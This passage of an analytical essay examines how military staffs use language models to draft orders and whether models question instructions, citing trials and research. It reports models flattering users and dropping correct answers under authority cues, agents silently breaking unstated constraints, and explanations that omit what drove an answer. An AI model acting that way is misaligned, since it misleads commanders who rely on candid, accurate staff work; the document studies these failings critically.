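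An investigator needs records to divide the blame like this. The 1948 judges could separate Lehmann's good changes from his bad ones only because the drafts, letters and marginal notes had survived. A headquarters that keeps only the final text cannot tell whether the officer or the model introduced a particular sentence. If it also keeps the officer's instructions to the model and each draft, it may be able to tell more exactly than the judges could from Warlimont's initials. An officer who objected to the text would then have evidence of the objection, as the chiefs of staff of German army corps did until 1938.

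## What have military staffs had language models draft, and how good were the drafts?

US military staffs have had language models draft warning orders, operation orders, timelines, intelligence summaries and memos. Most of the public evidence comes from the people who ran the trials, and they measured speed much more often than accuracy. The fullest account is of a brigade from the 101st Airborne Division that used several AI tools for planning at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana, where Army brigades fight practice battles against a mock enemy.

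### A brigade's orders at Fort Polk

Captains Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, who served on the brigade's staff, described the exercise in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. The staff produced three complete brigade operation orders in about 23 hours each. That pace met the Army's rule that a headquarters should use no more than a third of the available planning time and leave the rest to its subordinate units.

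One order was for a complicated defensive operation. In the twelfth hour of planning, the lead plans officer talked through the operation in sequence, and the intelligence and fire support officers added details from their fields. A tool transcribed the twenty-minute walkthrough. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the order in the correct format.

A cycle of 23 hours would have left about ten hours between this draft and the finished order. The captains do not say how the staff spent them, but correcting and coordinating the draft probably took much of the time. The staff waited thirty minutes for a draft to correct, and a commander who needs an order he can sign should allow much longer.

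The staff also used AI tools at other stages. When the division's order arrived, one tool listed the order's limits, deadlines, and stated and implied tasks, and the brigade sent its battalions a warning order within an hour. Another tool arranged material from the documents into a draft for mission analysis. After the officers settled the plan, a tool drafted the timelines and coordination tables, which must change whenever the plan does. The brigade's executive officer also had a tool generate awkward questions for the staff to answer.

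The section chiefs found serious errors in the output. Some units had the wrong designations, and some phase lines (map lines for coordinating movement) were inverted. The drafts also included plausible names for control measures, the general term for such lines, areas and points, that did not exist in the original order. Some travel times were off by thirty to sixty minutes. The captains warn that any one of these errors in a published order could lead troops to fire on their own side or keep units from linking up.

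Human staffs make some of these mistakes too, as when a tired captain sometimes types the wrong battalion's number. He is much less likely to invent a phase line with a convincing name, so a reviewer used to human mistakes may not think to check whether a phase line exists.

The officers did some tasks entirely without AI. The plans officer developed the courses of action by hand, at the map, with the commander and the operations officer. The staff also did not use AI to determine the commander's intent, choose the decisive operation, authorise fires, accept risk or sign orders. The captains based these limits on their view that the Army commissions officers to bear command responsibility, not on any regulation.

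All of this comes from the captains who wrote the article, one of whom was the brigade's innovation officer. No second staff planned the same operations without the tools for comparison. The captains say they worked faster than most brigades do at a training centre, but give no figures for the others. They also don't count the errors or report what the centre's trainers thought of the orders. They credit the section chiefs with catching the errors, but any that nobody caught would be missing from their account. The article is good evidence that a staff can work this way and of what goes wrong when it does, but much weaker evidence that the orders were better than the same officers would have written unaided.

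### Formatting what officers have said

A staff can use a model to format what its officers have already said, to draft a text from documents, or to propose a decision. The brigade used models for formatting and drafting, and left the decisions to people. The distinction matters to a signer because who can catch an error depends on where the content came from.

The captains considered formatting their most important use of the tool. Planners think aloud, in fragments and corrections, and somebody then has to turn what they said into the five paragraphs of an Army order. In the captains' experience, the commander's intent often gets lost in the process. They say the tool preserved the officers' thinking and did not invent the tactical concept. Formatting should be the easiest use to check, because the officers who spoke can compare the draft with what they meant.

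That may well be true of the concept, but a tool invented control measures. The captains do not say whether it did so while formatting the officers' talk or while extracting tasks from the division's order. If formatting can introduce a phase line that nobody mentioned, the officers cannot assume that the draft contains only what they said. They have to compare it with the transcript, which uses up some of the time the tool saved.

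Formatting can also be difficult for a language model. AFCEA's *U.S. Central Command Employs Large Language Model-based Artificial Intelligence* describes an early attempt to use one at the headquarters that runs US operations in the Middle East. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the command had to summarise many more meetings and put the results into different templates for different readers. Sky Moore, its chief technology officer, said this was much harder than her office had expected. The list of presenters changed every time, and no fixed prompt reliably produced useful summaries.

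Today's models are much better than those of 2023, but a better model would not have solved all of Moore's problem, because somebody still has to know who will read the summary and what they need from it. The brigade at Fort Polk had an easier job in this respect, since the Army prescribes the format and contents of an operation order.

Marine Corps University's AI policy makes a similar distinction. People may use the tools to refine the structure, clarity, grammar and style of their own work, but may not use generated content to replace their own foundational analysis. The policy would probably allow the Fort Polk walkthrough, because the officers had done the analysis before the tool generated any text. It would probably not allow a staff officer to give a model the division's order and ask for an estimate.

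### Drafting from documents

When a model drafts from documents, nobody has worked out the content beforehand, and the officer receives a finished text about material he may have only skimmed. *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind, which took place at the US Army's Command and General Staff College. Its author, Thad Weist, is a retired lieutenant colonel who teaches tactics there.

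For two weeks, 61 students played the staff of the 25th Infantry Division in a simulated campaign that included a river crossing. The faculty had one officer to play the corps headquarters, which sends the division orders and news. He belonged to the Medical Service and had limited experience of targeting or intelligence collection. The faculty gave him a language model connected to two collections of documents containing Army doctrine, the corps order and the division's plans. With its help, he issued guidance on artillery, intelligence and other fields outside his own.

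In earlier years, the intelligence and executive summaries for this exercise rarely ran beyond three pages. With the model, they averaged twenty pages and included updated versions of the commander's intent and guidance on redistributing air support. Weist treats the added length as depth and calls the officer's guidance high-quality, but he reports no test of either claim, such as scoring the summaries for accuracy or comparing them with what an artillery or intelligence specialist would have written.

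The setting also hid errors. A headquarters that exists only for an exercise makes up much of its news, so if the model invented a report that a sister division had destroyed a rocket battery, the battery counted as destroyed. In a real corps, it would still be there. By the third day, the faculty was feeding the model's summaries back into the system, which was forecasting the enemy's movements five days ahead in a battle it was helping to write. Weist himself warns that relying too much on such tools may produce "voluminous but shallow products", which is a reasonable worry about a summary that has grown nearly sevenfold.

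Two trials with Marine Corps students provide more evidence about who uses a language model than about what it produces. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes the 2024–25 academic year at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, where Chapa taught and Cantu was a student. A small number of students had access to a model in four of that year's five planning exercises. They worked in operational planning teams, temporary groups of officers from different fields who develop a plan for a commander. The evidence comes from surveys and the vendor's data on how often students used the tool.

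The students used the tool most during mission analysis, when a team is still gathering ideas, and less as the plan took shape. Those who kept using it in later steps reported better answers. Chapa and Cantu suspect these students were a self-selected group who had persisted long enough to get good at it. Many others struggled to get anything useful from it and grew frustrated, or asked the person at the next desk instead.

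Students were also keener to use the model outside their own specialities. An Army artillery officer said he was much more eager to use it when the exercise assigned him to plan logistics or information operations. In the largest exercise, where many students worked in their own fields, they often found the answers redundant. Chapa and Cantu take this as a sign that a model adds most value outside the user's speciality, which is probably true for a student learning the basics of logistics. It is a concern for a commander, however, because the officers most inclined to use the model were those least able to tell whether its answer was right. The medical officer at the Army college was in the same position. Chapa and Cantu did not measure the quality of the plans, so they cannot say how often this mattered.

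The older trial used Hermes, an experimental planning model that a volunteer team from the AI company Scale AI built for an exercise at the Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting. Jensen and Tadross (2023), in *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning*, report that the team gave it doctrine, open-source intelligence and academic work on deterrence. While planning how to deter an adversary without fighting, students asked Hermes what a joint blockade is, how a certain country uses its submarines, and how trade and elections might affect a region.

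Hermes answered questions more than it drafted documents. The team logged the students' questions and talked informally with the students about using it. Jensen and Tadross conclude that the model helped planners refine their courses of action, but nothing they measured could have shown otherwise, and Tadross managed Scale AI's defence and intelligence accounts. They also noted that language models tend to struggle with distances and counting, and the faulty travel times at Fort Polk suggest that later tools still had some of the same trouble.

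### Proposing the decision

Models can also propose courses of action, a task the brigade's officers kept for themselves. This is the only use for which a published experiment compares people and machines on the same kind of problem, although it did not compare written staff work. The US Air Force ran the experiment in Las Vegas in September 2025, as the third in a series called DASH.

Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's official account, reports that six company teams and one Air Force team brought software, and that American, Canadian and British operators took part. The tasks included planning strikes and finding new bases for aircraft. People typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48 percent of these were "viable and tactically valid". The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's proposals were valid.

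Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiment, gave several reasons for caution in an interview reported in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training and put them under stress. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about twenty pages, but the company behind the best tool first cleaned up the briefing's spreadsheets and converted its narrative passages into a form the software could use. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational planning, and that proposing courses of action is one of thirteen steps towards a plan a force can carry out.

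The two percentages are not fully comparable either, because one is for the best of several tools and the other is for typical human performance. The Air Force has not published a score for the best human team. The measure was also narrow. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* explains it as whether a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the available forces, so a plan could meet it and still be a bad idea. The Air Force has not said that all the tools were language models, although Ohlund discussed the risk of language models fabricating information and said his team had seen no case of it.

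The result still matters despite these reservations, because a gap of 49 percentage points is large and real staffs also have to solve unfamiliar problems under stress, using documents they have just been handed. It is reasonable to conclude that, on a well-prepared problem with clear physical limits, good software can already produce workable options much faster than most people. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, called some of the output "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on.

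The previous experiment in the series had a less impressive result. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the software was about as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly twenty problems in an hour. Breaking Defense (2025) quoted Major General Robert Claude, who said that a person would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future because not all of them would work. Each tool produced about 300 solutions per problem, more than any commander will read, so a person or a program has to choose the few he sees. Lerch would have recognised this as the staff officer's job.

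Armies are also testing language models for drafting courses of action. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines one such experimental system, COA-GPT. Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, accepts that it could speed up planning but worries that staffs will trust its numerical scores too much, as the Pentagon under Robert McNamara trusted body counts in Vietnam. Units exaggerated enemy losses to please their superiors, and the figures could not measure how determined the enemy was. A model that ranks plans by expected casualties could be misleading for the same reasons, even if it explains its rankings fluently.

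Nobody appears to have published the experiment that would help a signer most. Two similar staffs would receive the same order from higher headquarters, and only one would use a language model. Experienced officers would then mark the resulting estimates and orders without knowing which staff wrote them. The training centres already have the staffs, scenarios and trainers to do this. Until one runs the experiment, claims that model-drafted orders are as good as human ones rest mainly on the opinions of the people who used the models.

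### What US forces use in late 2026

Many people now use language models for staff writing. The main tool is GenAI.mil, a Pentagon website that gives military personnel, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, and intends its version of ChatGPT for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Claude is not on the site because Anthropic insisted on contract terms barring its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon refused them.

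Use has grown quickly. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, counted 80,000 users of AI tools in December 2025 and 1.5 million on GenAI.mil by June 2026, according to DefenseScoop (2026). In September, Graham (2026) reported that GenAI.mil had more than 2 million users in one week, roughly two thirds of the three million or so people the Pentagon built the site for. None of these counts separates drafting, such as an officer writing a fuel annex, from other uses, such as a clerk asking about travel forms.

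Users can also build agents, which are assistants that carry out a task in several steps, and share them with a whole team. The Department of War's (the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon) *Launch of Agent Designer* promotes them for writing after-action reports and turning images into memos, with no programming needed. Officials had created 100,000 agents by April (DefenseScoop, 2026), and the Department of War counted hundreds of thousands by the end of June.

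A Pentagon task force helps units build such tools and has worked with the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps, according to Collins (2026) in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*. The task force's leader, Captain Ryan Hetrick, claims that one agent cut a cyber task at the 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15. He told a conference covered in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* that another agent cut the time to produce an incident report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds.

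These figures all come from officials and measure only time. A large time saving can leave little room for review. AFCEA's *Army's New AI/LLM Tools Boost Productivity* (2025) reports that the Army had to update 30,000 position descriptions, a job that would normally have taken 45 people 30 days. With a language model, three people finished it in less than two weeks. Assuming an eight-hour day, the old method allowed each person about 22 minutes per description. The new one allowed about 40 seconds, even if the three worked all 14 days. Unless somebody else reviewed the results, nobody can have read most of them carefully. That may not matter much for a position description, but it would for an annex to an order.

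Senior officials are not discouraging staff from drafting with AI. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes the practice spreading to documents that the department sends to Congress. Fortune (2026) reported in June that fewer than half of the department's employees were using AI and that it was unclear whether the work was any good. The usage figure is probably out of date, but the quality of the work is still unclear.

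The numbers may also overstate how much staff work has changed. Canter (2026), a civilian planner at the Pentagon, writes in *Automating the Action Officer* that action officers there do essentially the same work as their predecessors in 1956, which is writing papers, briefing and coordinating. He would happily let software route each task to the right office, having once received one that was weeks overdue after several offices had passed it around. He considers analysis the riskiest part to automate, because a staff that automates too much of it can't explain how it reached its conclusions.

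Secrecy also limits what staffs can draft with models. The models on GenAI.mil are approved for sensitive but unclassified material, whereas orders for real operations are often secret. The tools at Fort Polk ran on an unclassified network with a good connection, and the captains admit that a brigade at war might have neither the connection nor permission to use them. Some classified headquarters have their own tools, such as Central Command's CENTGPT, which runs on the military's secret network and had more than 500 users by late 2024. But for now, most staffs can get a model's help more easily with a training memo than with an attack order.

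Little is public about staff writing with language models in other armed forces. The Canadian and British operators in Las Vegas were guests at an American experiment, and Gallitelli was writing about a system still under test. According to *The Machine Staff*, Chinese procurement documents describe AI decision-support systems partly as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in the officer corps. An army that buys a model for this reason will have particular trouble checking the model's drafts, because the same officers would have to check them.

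### What the written rules require

The services' rules make the user responsible. The U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024), an early example, stated that users were responsible for products and decisions they made with a tool's help, though not inherently for what the tool produced. Users were to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use". They were also to label any document that a tool had written in whole or in part, which would be useful to a commander.

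A more recent U.S. Marine Corps message, *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (January 2026), warns that the tools may produce inaccurate, biased or incomplete information. It requires personnel to evaluate and verify anything from GenAI.mil before using it for official purposes, and it holds them accountable for any resulting product. Semper Admin Portal's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform* lists the errors users should expect to catch, including fabricated references, miscounts and misquotations. Central Command requires people to sign a statement before they get a CENTGPT account, accepting responsibility for whatever they present, regardless of what the model gave them.

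These rules work well enough for a memo that one officer adopts, but less well for an operation order. At Fort Polk, one officer talked while two others interrupted, a tool wrote the draft, the section chiefs corrected it and the commander approved it, so it is not obvious which of them was "the user". Shared agents make the user even harder to identify, because the person who runs one may not know what instructions its builder gave it. A headquarters could settle this by naming the officer who is responsible for each part of an order, as it already does when it assigns annexes to sections.

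Requiring staff to verify a draft doesn't give them the time or knowledge to do it. Pharathikoune (2025), in *Enhancing Military Operational Effectiveness through the Integration of CAMO and NIPR GPT*, published by the Center for Army Lessons Learned, says that a subject matter expert should always review and validate the output of two earlier military tools. But the medical officer at the staff college was using a model because no such expert was available.

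The Pentagon has an office to help with such problems, but it is short of people. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on it in October 2026. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), the division for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts as of February, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April. A council meant to share lessons across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because the division was busy writing guidance on generative AI. Officials told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while the office was being reorganised.

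## Does a language model question its instructions as a staff officer should?

A language model usually doesn't question its instructions unless somebody tells it to. In recent tests, models given vague or incomplete tasks mostly guessed what the user wanted and carried on. They can produce probing questions about a plan when an officer asks, which is useful but only partly replaces a staff officer who speaks up unprompted.

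A staff officer can question an instruction by asking for missing information: "Which of the two bridges does the division want by Friday?" He can challenge a premise: "The order depends on the northern bridge carrying tanks, and it can't." Or he can object to the action: "We can cross there, but we would lose a battalion, and I recommend against it." These are separate skills, so an officer who readily asks for missing details may still never tell the colonel that his plan is bad.

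### What doctrine expects of the drafter

Lerch's rule that questions go to colleagues and not to the chief works when a colleague has the answer. An engineer, for example, knows how much weight a bridge will carry. The rule works badly when only the chief has the answer, such as how many casualties he would accept to get across by Friday.

A language model that answers every request at once follows Lerch's most famous line but not the advice that makes it workable. The model can't go and ask the engineer, so somebody has to connect it to the engineer's data or bring it his answer. That person must first realise that the bridge is in doubt.

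Later doctrine puts more weight on candour. In its 1997 staff manual, the U.S. Army expects a staff officer to have the moral courage to bring bad news as well as good, and treats this as part of loyalty to the commander. The officer also owes loyalty to the soldiers who will carry out his recommendation. He must make a full effort even when he expects the commander to reject the result. The U.S. Army's *TC 1-05* (2005), a training circular for chaplains, repeats much of this and adds that staff officers tell the commander what they believe, "not what the commander wants to hear".

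Under the 1997 manual, as under the Marine Corps handbook, the officer should present the alternatives along with his recommendation, and he should be candid about their disadvantages.

Coordination can also bring a disagreement to the signer's attention when the drafter has noticed nothing wrong. Suppose the G-3 drafts an order to cross the northern bridge, and the engineer records a nonconcurrence because the bridge is too weak. The G-3 can change the route, persuade the engineer that he is mistaken, or leave the dispute unresolved. If it is unresolved, the objection normally goes up with the order, and the commander decides knowing that his engineer disagrees. The disagreement is then on record, as such disagreements once were in the war diaries of German corps.

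The weak point is that the action officer wants a paper with no objections. He can settle a nonconcurrence with a vague phrase, such as "crossing sites as conditions permit", that satisfies everyone but does not address the weak bridge.

This system still works when a model writes the draft, provided that the engineer actually reads it. His review makes up for some of what the model fails to question, but not all of it, because he checks the draft against what he knows about bridges and may not know what the commander meant by "secure the crossing".

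### Asking for missing information

The details commanders leave out of their instructions are seldom random. According to *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), people making a request often omit what seems obvious to them, even when the request has several reasonable readings. A commander who has been thinking about one bridge all week may write "the bridge" without saying which one.

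Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment on what models do with such requests, in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code and database queries, into pieces. One task was a school arithmetic problem about how long a boy needs to make sixty snowballs when some of them melt. In the split version, the first message asked only how long it would be before he was ready for the snowball fight. A second model, playing the user, then supplied at most one further fact per turn.

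Laban and colleagues found that all fifteen models did worse when they received an instruction in pieces than when they had all of it at the start. They report a fall in average score from 90 to 65 percent in one place and an average drop of 39 percent in another, so the exact size is unclear. The models assumed what they hadn't been told, offered full solutions too early, and then relied too much on their own wrong attempts after the missing facts arrived.

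*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) disputes the explanation. The simulated user was passive and did not correct the model's wrong assumptions, though a real user might have. Much of the lost performance came back when a program rewrote the user's messages to suit the model, which suggests that the models misread the user rather than lacked ability. Laban and colleagues had argued that their simulation was, if anything, too easy, because every conversation eventually supplied all the facts. Both points can be true. A commander who gives guidance a piece at a time should probably have somebody restate all of it before the model produces the next draft.

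Those fifteen models are now old, but newer ones also tend to guess. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 48 computer tasks such as setting file permissions and transcribing audio. Each task had a complete version and six versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. Each model ran in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and information), for a total of 20,160 runs.

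When the instructions were defective, the agents asked for clarification in about 9 to 11 percent of runs on three of the harnesses and in 27 percent on the fourth. They succeeded in 76.5 percent of runs with complete instructions, but in 12.5 percent when the goal was missing. Some of this drop came from agents rightly stopping to ask a question, because they got no reply and the run counted as unfinished.

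The result for missing constraints is more worrying for a headquarters. The agents completed the task in 77.5 percent of these runs, about as often as with full instructions, but in every completed run they broke an unstated limit. The test is harsh because the agents could not have known all the limits, whereas a staff officer has learned the standing rules and does not need each order to repeat them. But he would also be expected to ask before using something that looked off limits, and the agents seldom did.

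Huang and colleagues also estimated how much answers to the agents' questions would have helped. They replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. Estimated success rose by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only about 3 when constraints were missing. A commander would probably prefer a drafter whose questions helped mostly with the constraints, since he will notice if an order has the wrong objective but may not notice if it sends a convoy down a road reserved for refugees.

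None of these tasks looks much like a staff estimate. The work of research agents, which search for documents and write long reports with citations, is a closer match. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) first studied how three junior researchers revised their questions after an unsatisfactory answer. The junior researchers had most often left out the scope, such as the time, place or population. Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing benchmarks and gave both versions to three agents.

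An agent built on GPT-5.4 asked for clarification on 12.6 to 18.1 percent of the vaguest questions, depending on the benchmark. The other two agents asked on 2 percent or fewer. Another model graded the answers against the complete question, and their quality fell by 26 to 65 percent. For example, one question was about a drug for bleeding after a tonsil operation. Without the mention of tonsils, one agent wrote mainly about patients coughing up blood, and its score halved.

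The citations remained as sound as before. Checking references is one of the few ways a signer can test an estimate on a subject he doesn't know, so an estimate that describes the wrong river can still pass his check.

Sometimes the agents stated an assumption and carried on, as a sensible officer does when the commander cannot be reached. But in three of the four conditions, these answers lost more quality than those in which the agent had noticed no gap. Wen and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents noticed only the worst gaps. Even so, a stated assumption is better for the signer than a hidden one because he can strike it out.

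Models often answer a question even when they can recognize that it is ambiguous. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a thousand questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. One asked where fighting happened in the First World War, which could mean a continent, a front or a single battle. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models spotted the ambiguous ones fairly well, often 60 to 80 percent of the time. When given the questions without that instruction, the models almost always answered, and none asked for clarification more than about 5 percent of the time.

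Supplying background passages made the models ask even less. This is awkward for staff work, where the natural way to help a model is to give it the whole division order. Su and Cardie think the models treat the passages as a sign that the question has an answer. They blame training, because it rewards responses that people rate as helpful and people like to get answers.

Models should not simply ask more questions, because some already ask too many. *LHAW* (2026) tested agents on long tasks in which they could put questions to a simulated user. GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38 percent of the trials in which it asked any questions. Lerch wrote his memorandum because of officers who did the same. Gemini models asked too little in 31 percent of the trials in which they asked any questions.

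### Challenging a premise

A drafter may notice that a fact is missing, but to catch a false one he has to compare it with something else he knows. Models tended to go along with flawed premises in benchmarks from 2022 to 2024, according to the literature review in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026).

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) is the most relevant newer evidence on planning. It covers four models on short problems that required 2 to 30 actions. Some problems had no solution, but the models rarely recognised this and kept trying to solve them, even though the instructions warned that a problem might be impossible. When an agent could inspect the situation before acting, it tended to commit to an action that might be dangerous or impossible without doing so. A staff makes the same mistake when it plans to cross a bridge that nobody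 has inspected.

In a headquarters, many false premises come from authoritative sources, such as the corps order or an intelligence summary. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) measured how much a claim of authority sways a model. They asked eight models trivia questions, then asked again with a note saying that a "verified source" gave a particular wrong answer. Seven of the models switched to that answer on between 45 and 88 percent of the questions they had first answered correctly. When the researchers varied the wording for five of the models, a hedged suggestion had the least effect and a verified source the most.

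They also tried a note in which the user claimed to be an expert and was "pretty sure" of the wrong answer. In most of the models, this had less effect than the verified source. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) similarly reports that when a supposedly reliable source contradicted the user, models more often sided with the source. If this carries over to staff work, a wrong figure in the documents a major attaches is more dangerous than one he types into his request.

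A captain should usually trust the corps order over his own hunch, and a model that argued with every document would be useless. But the models in Kumar and Chopra's test had already given the right answer and dropped it because of a label. This is avoidable, because the eighth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave no more wrong answers with either note than without one.

*Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) found that a wrong claim swayed all five models markedly more when several authorities backed it than when only one did. Moving the claim to the end of the prompt also increased deference, by up to 9.9 percentage points, even though the wording stayed the same. Military documents often repeat each other, so if one patrol misjudges the bridge, its estimate can appear in the intelligence summary, the corps order and the commander's guidance, and look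 like three authorities.

These experiments used trivia or similar questions with known answers, and none gave the user a military rank. "The commanding general believes" could plausibly have a similar effect to "the verified source says", but the 88 percent figure doesn't measure that.

### Objecting to the plan

A model can get every fact right and still help a commander do something foolish. One reason is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. To measure it in advice to people making a choice, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) counted the considerations a model offered for and against their view. Every model in the audit gave more support than opposition. The earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but there has been no significant trend since 2024.

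A model that supports users' choices more often than it opposes them is not necessarily wrong, because some choices are good. Comparing models with human advisers is more informative. *PARROT* (2025) summarises a benchmark called ELEPHANT, in which eleven models answered 10,404 queries and affirmed people seeking advice far more often than humans did. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a related study, which found that AI systems approve of users' actions more often than humans do, even when the action is unsafe or unethical.

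Both comparisons concern personal advice, where the human adviser, unlike a major who briefs a general, has nothing to fear from the person asking. The figures therefore show that models are more agreeable than disinterested people, but not whether they are more agreeable than subordinates.

Studies also define sycophancy differently. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found five different ways of measuring it in the literature and no research on whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. The studies agree on the direction, but their percentages can't be compared because they measure different things.

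It is probably harder for a model to question an instruction when drafting an order than when giving advice. Someone who asks "Should I cross at the northern bridge?" invites an opinion, but when a plans officer tells a model to write the order for that crossing, the model would have to volunteer any objection. None of these studies gave a model a bad operational plan and counted how often it objected before drafting the order. A training centre could do this in an afternoon with old exercise plans whose faults the trainers already know.

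### How often officers speak up

The manuals describe an officer who always tells the commander the truth. In practice, the commander writes the performance reports that affect an officer's career, which gives the officer a reason to withhold bad news. The army keeps reminding staff officers to deliver it, presumably because some don't.

Civilian research supports the suspicion. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees and found that most had at some point kept a concern from a superior. The reason they gave most often was fear of being seen in a negative light. The sample was small, the study wasn't about military staffs, and it measured how many people had ever stayed silent rather than how often they did so. Its results therefore can't be compared with the 9 to 11 percent of runs in which Huang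 and colleagues' agents asked a question. A direct comparison would require giving the same defective instructions to a group of captains.

The comparison with an ideal officer is therefore unfair to the model. But officers and models seem to stay silent for different reasons. A captain who says nothing about the weak bridge may know that it is weak, and a good commander can get him to say so by asking privately or by rewarding the last person who brought bad news. A model may fail to object because it has accepted the order's description of the bridge, or because its training favoured agreeable answers. *PARROT* cites an estimate by Sharma and colleagues that people were about 6 percent more likely to prefer an answer if it matched a user's beliefs. A commander can't fix that by being approachable, but he can have somebody ask the model directly.

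### Questions on request

According to the Modern War Institute article, the brigade executive officer at Fort Polk used a tool to generate questions about each of the staff's fields. He took them into the meeting where the staff fits the parts of the plan together. One was what the brigade's biggest vulnerability would be while one unit passed through another's lines. Another was what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early.

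These are good questions, and the second could expose a mismatch between an order and its artillery annex. A tool can also ask them without embarrassing a captain in front of his colleagues. The captains' article calls such questioning the most underappreciated use of these tools, but it doesn't report whether any question changed the plan.

Eads (2025) describes a more ambitious version in *My Commander Is Available 24/7*. As executive officer of the 2nd Cavalry Regiment in Germany, he used ChatGPT to build a simulation of his commander, Colonel Donald Neal. He spent about eight hours answering the program's questions about Neal and gave it Neal's written guidance, standards for staff work and personality test summary. The simulation, named D6.1 after Neal's call sign, reviewed and commented on the staff's drafts at any hour.

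A language model that plays the chief is clearly useful as a critic of drafts, and it makes Lerch's advice to put yourself in the chief's place easier to follow. An officer can find out at midnight that his paper lacks something the colonel always wants, and fix it before the colonel wastes ten minutes on it.

But D6.1 is a poor substitute for dissent. Eads built it to mirror Neal's preferences, so it should catch a draft that departs from them but is less likely to flag problems with the preferences themselves. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) offers some indirect evidence that this design makes agreement more likely. Adding information about the user increased agreement with that user in every model tested except GPT 5.1, though those models were talking to the person described, whereas D6.1 was playing Neal.

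Besides criticising, D6.1 wrote the mission statement, the criteria for judging courses of action and the commander's planning guidance during a command post exercise, so the staff never had to wait for him. Only a commander can supply some of these. If the staff asks D6.1 how much risk Neal would accept, it gets a fluent guess in Neal's style, and nobody asks Neal. Eads reports that planning took about half as long, but does not say how often Neal agreed with D6.1. He warns against relying on the tool without checking its output.

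Eads also suggests using a language model to simulate an enemy commander, based on speeches and known doctrine, for the staff to plan against. This comes closer to real opposition because an enemy has no reason to like the plan.

A headquarters can get some of the benefit of unprompted questioning by requiring every model draft to list missing facts, the model's assumptions, and the best case against the plan, so that nobody has to remember to ask for them. Su and Cardie's results suggest that this would bring out doubts that models otherwise leave out of their answers. The difference between harnesses in Huang and colleagues' experiment also suggests that how often a model asks questions depends a good deal on the software around it, which an army can specify when it buys the system.

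Telling the model to find objections would work less well for false premises. The planning models had a standing warning that some problems were impossible, but they still rarely recognised the impossible ones. The instruction would also produce false alarms, since most of Su and Cardie's models were worse at recognising clear questions than ambiguous ones. The commander pays attention when the engineer nonconcurs partly because the engineer doesn't do it every day. A model told to find objections will find them in good and bad plans alike, and a staff that has read forty lists of objections may skim the next. The headquarters could check whether the lists are worth reading by planting known faults in some old plans, leaving others sound, and comparing the model's objections to the two groups.

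Someone also has to take the objection to the commander. An officer who thinks the bridge will collapse can raise the problem again in the morning, go to the chief of staff, or nonconcur. The model's objection stays in the draft until a person acts on it. If the weak bridge is seventh on the model's list of objections, and the officer who adopts the draft deletes the list because the colonel likes a single page without comments, the colonel will sign without hearing about the bridge.

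## Can a language model defend the reasoning behind its draft?

A language model can explain its draft on request, but the explanation may not describe what produced the draft. In experiments, models often left out of their explanations a cue that had changed their answer. Some also gave up correct answers when a user disputed them without evidence. A signer can still protect himself to a fair degree by checking the draft's claims against their sources, because that check does not depend on the model's explanation.

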